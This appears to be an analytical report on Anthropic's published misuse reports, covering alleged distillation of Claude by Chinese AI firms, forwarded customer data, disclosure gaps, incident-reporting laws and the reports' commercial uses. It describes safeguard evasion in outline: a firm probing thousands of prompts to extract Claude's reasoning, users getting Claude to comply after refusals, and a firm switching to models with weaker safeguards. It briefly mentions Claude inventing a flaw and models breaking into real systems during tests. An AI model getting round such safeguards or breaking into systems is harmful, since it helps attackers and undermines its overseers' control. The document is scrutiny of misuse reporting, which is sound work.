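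A direct measurement would require training two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models, but Anthropic could publish its experiments so that others could repeat them on an open model.

### Customers' requests and their privacy

According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about an eighth of what Moonshot sent in an average ten days, so if the period was typical, forwarding was probably a small part of the campaign.

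DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who were using its models through other companies' programming tools, including Claude Code. Xiaomi's customers apparently received answers from Xiaomi's own model, but the company later ran their saved conversations through Claude. Anthropic suspected that Xiaomi had extended a free trial partly to gather such conversations, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. The timing fits that suspicion, but companies have many reasons to extend a free trial.

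If these accounts are right, customers unknowingly sent confidential work to a foreign company. One DeepSeek customer exposed working login details for a Russian government database linked to the defence ministry. Another was building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. Xiaomi's traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages.

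Anthropic read some of this material and described it publicly. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had asked Kimi whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The person being watched has a claim to privacy too, and almost certainly did not know that two AI companies had received the footage.

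Anthropic had good reasons to read part of what it received. The contents helped show that the requests came from customers rather than Moonshot's engineers, and Anthropic's warning told customers about a risk that Moonshot and DeepSeek had apparently kept from them. But these customers had never agreed to deal with Anthropic, and it could have demonstrated the forwarding without describing so many of their projects. Anthropic did not say how long it would keep the material, whether it had warned the owners of the exposed login details, or whether it had given any of the material to the US government.

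China's internet regulator began investigating within two weeks. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cited people with knowledge of the investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reported that the regulator had summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at those two, but had not decided on any penalty. ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) reported that the regulator was examining whether they had broken China's data transfer laws. Alibaba was not a focus despite its much larger campaign, which suggests that the regulator cared more about data leaving China than about the copying.

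### Whether safeguards carry over to copied models

Anthropic argues that copying also endangers the public, because a model trained on Claude's answers can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. This is clearly true of the classifiers and account checks, which run on Anthropic's systems and do not appear in Claude's answers. It is less clear for the refusals Claude learned in training, because the new model might learn some of them if they were in the collected material. But a company looking for useful answers has little reason to keep refusals.

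Anthropic also reported that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. This is plausible, but the company again did not include the details of its research.

Zhipu is a more concrete cause for concern because it deliberately sought hacking ability. It wrote hacking challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Strong safeguards can therefore protect one model from copying, but Zhipu switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

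A company that builds a capable model lacks Anthropic's safeguards, such as its classifiers, whether or not it distilled the model from Claude. It can still add its own protections. Distillation adds the danger that capable models with weak protections may arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how much the student model gains from Claude, which can't be determined from the number of exchanges.

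### Denials, criticism and outside evidence

None of the accused companies appears to have answered the allegations in detail. The three named in February did not immediately respond to Reuters (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba had not replied to a Chinese state-run newspaper when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies less than three months later.

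The Chinese government has been more outspoken. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that such claims had no evidence and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day weakens that argument, though training on the answers would take longer. The ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts.

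Some American critics accept that abuse happens but object to how Anthropic describes it. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because it could discredit distillation itself, which universities and small companies need. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise distinguishes ordinary distillation from mass access through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also uses "illicit distillation", which partly meets this objection, but it has kept "distillation attacks".

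In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the accusations with Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over its use of books. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it is irrelevant to whether the copying took place.

Kevin Xu, a technology writer who visited the three companies accused in February, argued in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) that independent companies copy because they lack good data, whereas the AI divisions of large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The accusation against Alibaba became public about a week later. If it is correct, a company with plenty of its own data also copied Claude.

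Anthropic is the investigator, the injured party and a competitor, and it also cites the copying to argue for export controls on chips, so evidence from others matters more than usual. According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. Google published its own account of such copying that year. Both companies have their own records, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread ordinary traffic, but they share its commercial interest.

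Two days before Anthropic's September report, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quoted the agencies' conclusion that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not claim it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

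The agencies named five of the seven companies on Anthropic's list. They left out Xiaomi and SenseTime and added StepFun, so they did not simply repeat the list, but they may still have relied on information from American AI companies. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that upcoming talks between the two governments explained the timing.

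The Next Web reported that the White House said Moonshot had copied Fable, but in its published evidence Anthropic described only one company, Zhipu, as trying to use Fable.

Mistaken accusations could also affect ordinary customers. The agencies advised AI companies to secretly give suspected copiers subtly altered answers, and a customer wrongly suspected of copying would have no way to know that the answers had been changed.

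The outside sources make it likely that Chinese companies have copied American models on a large scale, but they do not confirm Anthropic's exchange counts or its account of the forwarded requests. The Chinese regulator could best check the forwarding, because it can question the companies' staff and has no interest in helping Anthropic. It does not appear to have published any findings.

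## How much the reports disclose

Anthropic gave totals and time periods for most of the copying campaigns but is rarely that specific about other kinds of misuse. The amount of detail about a case also depends on which report it appeared in.

The table compares the four misuse reports and the June 2026 study of banned accounts. "Partly" means Anthropic gave the information for only some cases or left out an important part of it. Outside confirmation counts only if Anthropic cited it at the time. The March 2025 entries are for the main post, not the longer report on the influence network that Anthropic published with it.

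| Information | March 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models used | Absent | Absent; products only | Absent; product only | Absent; products only | Partly; exact versions in some cases |
| Accounts involved | Partly; one case | Partly; a few cases | Absent | Given; 832 | Partly; some cases |
| How Anthropic found the activity | Partly; general methods | Partly; six of ten cases | Partly; sustained activity triggered detection | Partly; two routes, not counted separately | Partly; influence cases but not hacking cases |
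| How long it ran | Absent | Partly; a few cases | Partly; date found, but not the start | Absent; study period only | Partly; some cases |
| Safeguard failures | Absent | Partly; one cover story | Partly; how the hackers deceived Claude | Absent | Partly; many admissions, few rates |
| Evidence for attribution | Absent | Partly; some cases | Absent | Absent; users anonymised | Partly; strong in some cases |
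| Indicators of compromise | Absent | Partly; a handful | Absent | Absent | Partly; long lists for many cases |
| Victims | Partly; broad groups | Partly; sectors and some counts | Partly; sectors and a rough count of targets | Absent | Partly; counts, and some targets named |
| Outside confirmation | Absent | Partly; the FBI, for example | Absent | Absent | Partly; Microsoft, for example |

The reports fully disclose only one of the 45 entries, the number of accounts in the June study. That study gives little else about individual cases because Guru and colleagues anonymised the users and mostly reported totals.

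Anthropic gave less detail in its November 2025 report than in the August one, although it made a bigger claim, and critics quickly complained about the lack of evidence.

### Better indicators and franker admissions

The clearest improvement is in indicators of compromise. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it had shared indicators with "third-party safety teams". Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reported that the company had published no technical indicators such as internet addresses or prompts. Anthropic had published neither of those, but its full report did include a criminal's website and email address. In September 2026, Anthropic published web domains, network addresses, app identifiers and account names for many of its hacking, influence and fraud cases.

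These lists have limits. Anthropic dated one network address from the dating-app case to April, five months before publication. An address that old can help a company search its past records but may not stop a current attack. In several surveillance cases, the "indicators" were descriptions of the users' vocabulary, report templates and targets. Another AI company might recognise the same customer from these, but a victim can't search a computer for them. Anthropic published no indicators for the weapons, biology or distillation cases.

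Anthropic has also become franker about its safeguards. In its first misuse report, it wrote that they prevented many harmful outputs and described no particular failure. In September 2026, it wrote that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against the Chinese security services. Claude refused one user at first but complied after further prompting, and it complied with another user's requests across many sessions without any intervention. These admissions are valuable because outsiders could hardly have discovered the failures themselves.

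Anthropic rarely says how often the safeguards failed. It did report that Claude refused nine out of ten requests from the Iranian spyware developer. In a copying case, it said a company had tried more than 12,000 requests to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but Anthropic did not say how many worked. The company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign, so the safeguards' failures did real damage even though they were rare.

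Anthropic discloses some details late. In August 2025 it reported that an extortion campaign had affected at least 17 organisations in "just the last month", but did not say when it had discovered the campaign. Three months later, in its espionage report, Anthropic said it had identified the campaign in June. The "last month" may therefore have ended well before the August report came out.

### The missing denominator

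Anthropic described four cases in March 2025 and 44 in September 2026, if each GTG number and each biological case counts as one. The increase could mean that misuse had grown, that Anthropic had more investigators or that it had become more willing to publish. Readers can't tell from the cases, because the company chose them for being notable.

None of the five publications includes a denominator needed to work out how common misuse is, such as the number of people using Claude or the number of conversations Anthropic had checked. Anthropic also didn't say how many investigations it had opened, so readers can't tell whether the published cases are most of its serious cases or a small selection.

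The closest substitute is the number of accounts Anthropic bans, which it publishes every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the 2026 edition, except those for the second half of 2025, which come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
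|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but it is unclear whether dangerous misuse also rose, because Anthropic does not break down the total by reason. A ban for hacking counts the same as a ban for using Claude from an unsupported country. The later totals may also include more kinds of ban. Until mid-2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, but it now also lists violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

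The totals also count accounts, not people. One reseller network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and the person who wrote false news for rural Bangladesh used 29. Resellers may have caused much of the increase in 2026, but Anthropic has not said so.

The reports cover a small sample compared with the number of accounts Anthropic bans. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025. The June study covered 832 accounts from a period that mostly overlaps with that year, or about one for every 2,600 bans. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 2.1 million belonged to hackers, so this ratio can't be used as the share of hackers' accounts that Anthropic studied.

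The appeals offer some evidence about mistaken bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from 3 to 4% in the earlier periods. This could mean that Anthropic was banning more innocent users or reviewing appeals more generously. The true error rate is unknown, because some people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal.

Anthropic already publishes more detailed figures on child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It counted known images, newly identified images and other offences such as grooming separately. American law requires companies to report child abuse material that they find. Anthropic publishes no similar breakdown for hacking, fraud or surveillance.

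Even a full breakdown of bans would leave out the misuse Anthropic missed. The company could use tips from outsiders to estimate how much it misses. Suppose researchers reported 100 abusive accounts and Anthropic had already banned 60. That would suggest it catches about 60% of such accounts, as long as the researchers' cases were not unusually easy or hard to detect. Anthropic has said which of its influence cases began with tips, but not how many other tips concerned accounts it had already banned.

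### The countries in the reports

Anthropic linked two-thirds of the 39 GTG numbers in the September 2026 report to China (16), Russia (5) and Iran (5). Seven of the Chinese numbers belong to the companies accused of copying Claude.

The other cases involve people or organisations in France, Bangladesh, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, Mali and Yemen. Anthropic also named the exiled Iranian opposition, an apparently Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company and a Turkish company that denies involvement. The August 2025 report adds North Korea and the United Kingdom. Anthropic gave only a language for several criminals, and it withheld the countries in the biological cases.

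A country's presence on this list means that Anthropic found at least one case there, not that misuse is common. Axios wrote that governments were turning to Claude to automate spying, and gave examples from Mali, China and Iran. These examples show that some governments do this, but not how many.

A country's absence from the reports shows even less. Anthropic did not place any of the people it reported on in the United States, but Americans do misuse AI services. In 2025 Microsoft sued members of Storm-2139, a group that sold access to AI services through stolen keys, and said that two of the people it had identified were in Illinois and Florida. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) mentioned the lawsuit when it covered Anthropic's first misuse report.

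Anthropic's rules make some countries more likely to appear in its reports. People in China, Russia and Iran break the rules just by using Claude. To get access, they rely on resellers and disguised connections, which are among the signs Anthropic looks for. A fraudster in the United States can use an ordinary account, which doesn't show those signs.

Anthropic also looks harder for misuse in some places than in others. Its 30-day review of biological research covered only activity "associated with adversarial state institutions", so it could not have found equally risky work at a laboratory in a friendly country. The reports leave out authorised government work because Anthropic does not count the US military's use of Claude under a contract as misuse unless the military breaks the agreed limits.

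A country might also be missing from the reports because its users prefer other models or hide their activity better, or because Anthropic investigated cases there but did not publish them. Its absence would be more informative if Anthropic said where it had looked and how many users it had there.

### Which omissions are justified

Anthropic's best reason for withholding information is to protect people. It did not name the scientists in its biological cases because it thought naming them or their laboratories could endanger them. There is a similar reason not to name hacked organisations, since publicity could attract more attackers. But Anthropic could report how many organisations were affected, or how many accounts it closed, without naming anyone.

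Ongoing investigations can justify a delay in disclosure. In September 2026 Anthropic was still tracing accounts connected to two of the Chinese surveillance operations, and publishing some technical details could have warned the people involved. This reason weakens with time, yet Anthropic appears never to have published the indicators from the 2025 espionage campaign.

The risk of teaching attackers is a good reason to withhold attack methods that work, including details of the cryptographic weaknesses Anthropic found. It can also justify keeping secret how investigators link accounts, because offenders could use that knowledge to avoid detection.

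Anthropic has not consistently withheld details that could help attackers. It revealed that Iranian propagandists had given themselves away by telling Claude where they worked, a mistake others can learn from. It also revealed that Zhipu had switched to Claude Opus 4.6 because Zhipu considered that model's safeguards weaker than Fable's. After publishing that, Anthropic can't easily argue that naming the model used in the 2025 espionage campaign would help attackers too much.

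Privacy is a fair reason for anonymising the 832 accounts in the June study, especially since some bans are mistaken. But in September Anthropic published the aliases of several suspected criminals and described the private projects of people who didn't know their requests had reached Claude. Anthropic seems to weigh privacy case by case and has not explained how.

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of offenders it catches. If that share were small, disclosing it might make others more willing to risk misusing Claude. Offenders would learn much less from the number of investigations Anthropic opened, or of accounts it banned for each kind of misuse. None of its reasons for secrecy explains why it leaves those figures out.

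### How other companies report misuse

OpenAI's threat reports, which began in early 2024, about a year before Anthropic's, have some of the same limits. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), OpenAI said that four of the ten cases probably came from China. It linked others to Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran, using qualifiers such as "likely" and "apparently". OpenAI also chose which cases to include, so the report does not show that China was responsible for 40% of misuse.

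OpenAI's reports are still a useful check on Anthropic's broader claims. In August and November 2025, Anthropic wrote that its cases probably reflected how people were misusing all the leading AI models, although it could see only the misuse of its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that offenders were adding AI to their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". A month later, Anthropic described a spy group that had built an entire attack system around Claude. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest that Anthropic's most striking case was not typical of the industry at the time.

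Anthropic and OpenAI agree that no single AI company sees the full extent of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that offenders rarely stay on one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of a job. If each company counted the accounts it had banned, the combined total would therefore include some offenders several times.

Both also rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, but comparing the ratings requires care. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a fake research institute that OpenAI put at the low end of Category Three. It explains that this category requires some sign that the content has reached real audiences on several platforms.

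Anthropic has been less strict. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, though it said it had no evidence of the content reaching a wider audience. Yet it put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it had found no such evidence. Three of Anthropic's nine influence cases are rated higher than the Malaysian one mainly because of where their content appeared, so the categories don't reliably show which operation reached more people.

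Google's January 2025 report on the misuse of its Gemini models compares countries across all the activity Google had identified, which Anthropic has never done. The report says that Iranian groups were the heaviest users among government-backed hackers, and that Iranian operators were responsible for three-quarters of the use by influence operations. These figures cover only the groups that Google already knew about, so they can't show how much misuse it missed.

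Microsoft has sometimes given stronger evidence about who was responsible. It named several defendants in the Storm-2139 lawsuit, where it had to support its claims in court. It withheld the names of the two Americans, rather than a whole category of information, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also explained why it linked the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard.

Google and Microsoft run email and cloud services and investigate attacks for customers, so they may see a victim's computer as well as the attacker's use of AI. Anthropic usually sees only the conversations with Claude, which explains many of the gaps in its information about victims, but not those about its own accounts and models.

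### What the law requires

Two American state laws require AI companies to report certain incidents, but they concern much rarer and more serious events than most of those in Anthropic's reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer of frontier models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of incident:

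- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

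The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most misuse. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have acted in one of a few specified ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks and crimes such as extortion or theft count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

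New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and lawmakers amended it to follow the California law closely. The main difference between the two laws on incident reports is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours.

Few of the published cases come close to these thresholds. A person directed the extortion campaign, and Anthropic reported no deaths or losses near $1 billion from it. In the 2025 espionage case, people approved the most important steps. The dating apps came closer on autonomy, because Claude ran the conversations by itself, but users' spending on virtual coins is very unlikely to have reached $1 billion.

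Other cases fall outside the laws because of the kind of harm involved. The laws do not list state surveillance or political manipulation, however many people they affect. The Yemeni rocket was a conventional weapon. The Chinese AI companies collected Claude's answers but did not steal its weights. The biological cases are closer in subject, but the second condition requires that the risk has already caused harm, and Anthropic found none.

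The laws do require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, and Anthropic's *Executive Summary* (2026) lists the framework beside the Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither law requires a company to publish regular figures on fraud, hacking or surveillance.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to regularly report figures on how they enforce their rules, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers only certain features of Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. About 80% of the accounts in the June study had misused Claude Code, a different product.

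Even if Anthropic reported a critical incident to California, the public might learn little about it. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised and combined information. For most misuse of Claude, Anthropic therefore decides whether the public hears about a case and how much evidence to publish.

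## Whom the reports serve

Anthropic publishes most of its findings by choice. In September 2026, it wrote that it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It also has commercial reasons to publish. It sells AI for defending against the attacks it describes, and it uses its findings to argue for policies that would hold back some of its competitors.

### Defenders

Security teams have benefited most when Anthropic told them about problems they could fix. The best example is the red team's work with Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws that Claude found in Firefox.

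Cases where a misuse report helped someone stop an attack are harder to find. Anthropic privately shared technical indicators from the 2025 espionage campaign. In December 2025, Graham told Congress that the recipients included other AI developers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, official transcript, 2026). None of the recipients appears to have said publicly what it did with the information.

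Security researchers complained that the public report on the campaign gave them nothing they could use. One, known as djnn, argued that the main purpose of such a report is to help other organisations find the same attack on their own networks. Djnn wanted to know which tools the hackers had used and how a response team could recognise an AI agent. Another, Kostas T, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators and techniques for a group that it believed was using language models.

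A general warning can still help if it changes what people do first. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, said there was "nothing new to defend against here" because the hackers had used existing tools. But he said defenders would have much less time to react.

Many organisations were already too slow to fix security flaws. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet. Attackers could exploit known flaws on a mass scale within a median of five days. For an organisation that far behind, a report on autonomous hacking makes fixing flaws faster more urgent, but it doesn't add a new task.

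On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shortened the deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix serious flaws, and gave the rise of AI-automated attacks as its main reason, according to *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic's reports may have contributed to that decision, but Google and others had given similar warnings.

Practitioners seem to want the reports. Four days after the September 2026 report came out, the website of the security specialist Daniel Miessler offered an AI-written summary, *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings*.

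In return, Anthropic gets tips from researchers and other companies, which have led it to several of its cases. It also gets the attention of people who buy security software.

### Congress and the case for chip controls

Anthropic's November 2025 report had a more visible effect in Washington. On 17 December, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud services, with the espionage campaign as its main example. The committee had invited Dario Amodei, but Graham testified. He described the frontier red team's job as building an "early warning system".

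Graham asked for more government testing of AI models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and more effort to get AI tools to defenders. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China.

Graham told Congress some things that Anthropic had left out of its report. He said the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, asked why it had taken so long. Graham said the hackers had not only deceived Claude but also used a private network to hide where they were working from.

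Members mostly used the case to support positions they already held. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, used it to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, linked it to staff cuts at CISA. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked Anthropic for the report and proposed a working group of industry experts that would report to Congress.

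Some members also made the case sound more alarming than Graham had. Magaziner called it an attack "against our country", but Graham had described the targets in his written statement as foreign governments and global companies. Josh Brecheen, a Republican, said the case showed that complex attacks now needed "little to no human interaction", although Graham had written that this attack still needed a person at several points.

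Graham corrected neither of them, though he corrected a member who seemed to think the hackers might still be inside Anthropic's systems. A witness may hesitate to contradict a member of Congress, but mistakes like these spread. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, later wrote of about 30 "US targets" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*.

Graham argued for chip controls by saying that they had kept China's own models behind, so the Chinese hackers had needed an American model, and Anthropic could detect them, stop them and tell the government. If China had more advanced chips, he wrote, it might build equally capable models without Anthropic's safeguards, and "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

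The second half of this argument is sound, since Anthropic can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. The first half goes beyond the evidence. The campaign shows that the hackers chose Claude, but not that they lacked an alternative or that chip controls were the reason. The controls also make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic, so they would help Anthropic's business even if they did nothing for security.

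Chip controls were already one of the company's priorities. Chhabra, another Anthropic official, planned to put them first among four recommendations to Congress that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. After the hearing, a member asked Graham in writing how AI safety measures should adapt to quantum computing. Graham again recommended testing, intelligence sharing and chip controls, and called chip controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

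Anthropic's accusations of illicit distillation serve its interests even more directly, because in them the company asks the government to act against its competitors. By July 2026 officials were considering whether to restrict powerful Chinese open-source models over alleged theft and security risks, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Such restrictions would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to Claude.

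The reports have had less visible influence on state laws. At the December hearing, LaMonica McIver, a Democrat, asked Coates about Trump's order against state AI rules that his administration considered burdensome. Coates wanted clear rules but warned against a patchwork. Neither mentioned the espionage campaign. Most of Anthropic's published cases would also fall outside the incident-reporting rules in California and New York.

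### Customers

Anthropic, which sells AI, advises organisations to use AI for defence. Graham told Congress that the company had tried out or deployed its models with "a large fraction of the world's largest cybersecurity companies". He also mentioned an Anthropic tool that checks code for flaws.

The advice is reasonable, and Google's Royal Hansen gave similar advice at the same hearing. He said defenders needed the kind of automation the hackers had used, and described a Google product that repairs flaws. But all four witnesses worked for companies that could profit from more spending on security technology. The subcommittees heard from nobody who could compare AI with cheaper measures, such as making staff use stronger passwords.

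The most capable tools are restricted. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. It also introduced the product to many of the world's largest technology companies, and a model too dangerous for general release sounds valuable.

The restrictions also have drawbacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its strict safeguards became a "source of humor" among security professionals, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately made its product less useful to these customers, which would be an odd choice if the warnings were only a sales technique.

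### The public and investors

Most people learn about the reports from the press, and the red team works to get that coverage. In the CV he gave Congress, Graham listed briefing allied governments and "top global media" as part of his job, and named 60 Minutes and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that had featured the team. The coverage gives the public an early account of new dangers, though few readers can check it.

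Anthropic gets a reputation for taking those dangers seriously. Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department official, told Goldman that companies known for safety and transparency help shape the rules, and that trust also determines who gets "the highest-value, most mission-critical deployments". Her point is milder than the charge that Anthropic exaggerates, because accurate reports would earn trust too.

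The company also sought that trust by setting up a national security advisory council in July 2025, with members including former senators and senior defence officials. In his disclosure form, Graham (2025) declared no federal grants or contracts related to the hearing's subject, though his testimony mentioned government agencies among Claude's users. Trust has not guaranteed government business, however. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

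The effect on investors is harder to establish. Anthropic announced $13 billion in new investment, at a valuation of $183 billion, about a week after its August 2025 misuse report. Its annual revenue was then running at more than $5 billion, which is a simpler explanation for the investors' interest. But near the start of his written statement to Congress, Graham described Anthropic as the world's fourth most valuable private company, which had nothing to do with the attack.

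A reputation for safety also invites scrutiny. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Barnes (2026) argued in the New Republic article *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* that "troubling questions" remained about the company's products.

### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Anthropic's critics accuse it of exaggerating dangers to sell its products. They also accuse it of regulatory capture, by which they mean frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt its rivals.

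Senator Chris Murphy responded to the November 2025 report by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him, and accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has also accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

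Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made both accusations. In March 2026 he told technology leaders that "Warning is good, scaring is less good", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). On 10 September, the day Anthropic published its longest misuse report, he said that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He was talking about the whole industry, so he may not have had the report in mind.

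These critics also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if governments restrict AI less, and Meta had released open models that stricter rules might have affected. Having such interests doesn't make the critics wrong or Anthropic's reports false.

Anthropic had overstated what its models could do before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of information security, wrote that Claude Opus could find complex vulnerabilities with very simple instructions. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that Claude appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience, which is a poor excuse because those readers were the least able to notice the mistake.

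The evidence for regulatory capture varies by policy. Chip controls would hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Tighter American rules on AI might also favour companies that already lead. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that such rules would cement the positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a press report quoted by Techdirt. But the transparency rules Graham recommended to Congress targeted the largest developers, including Anthropic, so they would do little to keep small companies out.

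Amodei has denied wanting to control the industry. In July 2025 he was asked about the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely, and he called it an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Anthropic added that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to his own company. His denial answers a claim about his beliefs, but he could be sincere and still support policies that help Anthropic.

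Jack Clark was more open about the commercial side. He told Goldman that he expected the red team's work to lead to "a far larger market for AI systems", but that its main purpose was to produce insights about safety, not products. Outsiders can't confirm which motive is stronger.

### What disclosure has cost

The reports have sometimes caused trouble for Anthropic, which suggests that they are not only advertising. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It also asked for marketing materials, which suggests that it may compare the companies' promises with their conduct.

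Twelve days later, on the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs. Anthropic had itself disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. The inquiry might have happened without this disclosure, since OpenAI and outside organisations had their own incidents to report.

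The company's warnings may also have contributed to a clash with the government in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive told officials that users might be able to get around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department then banned all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply.

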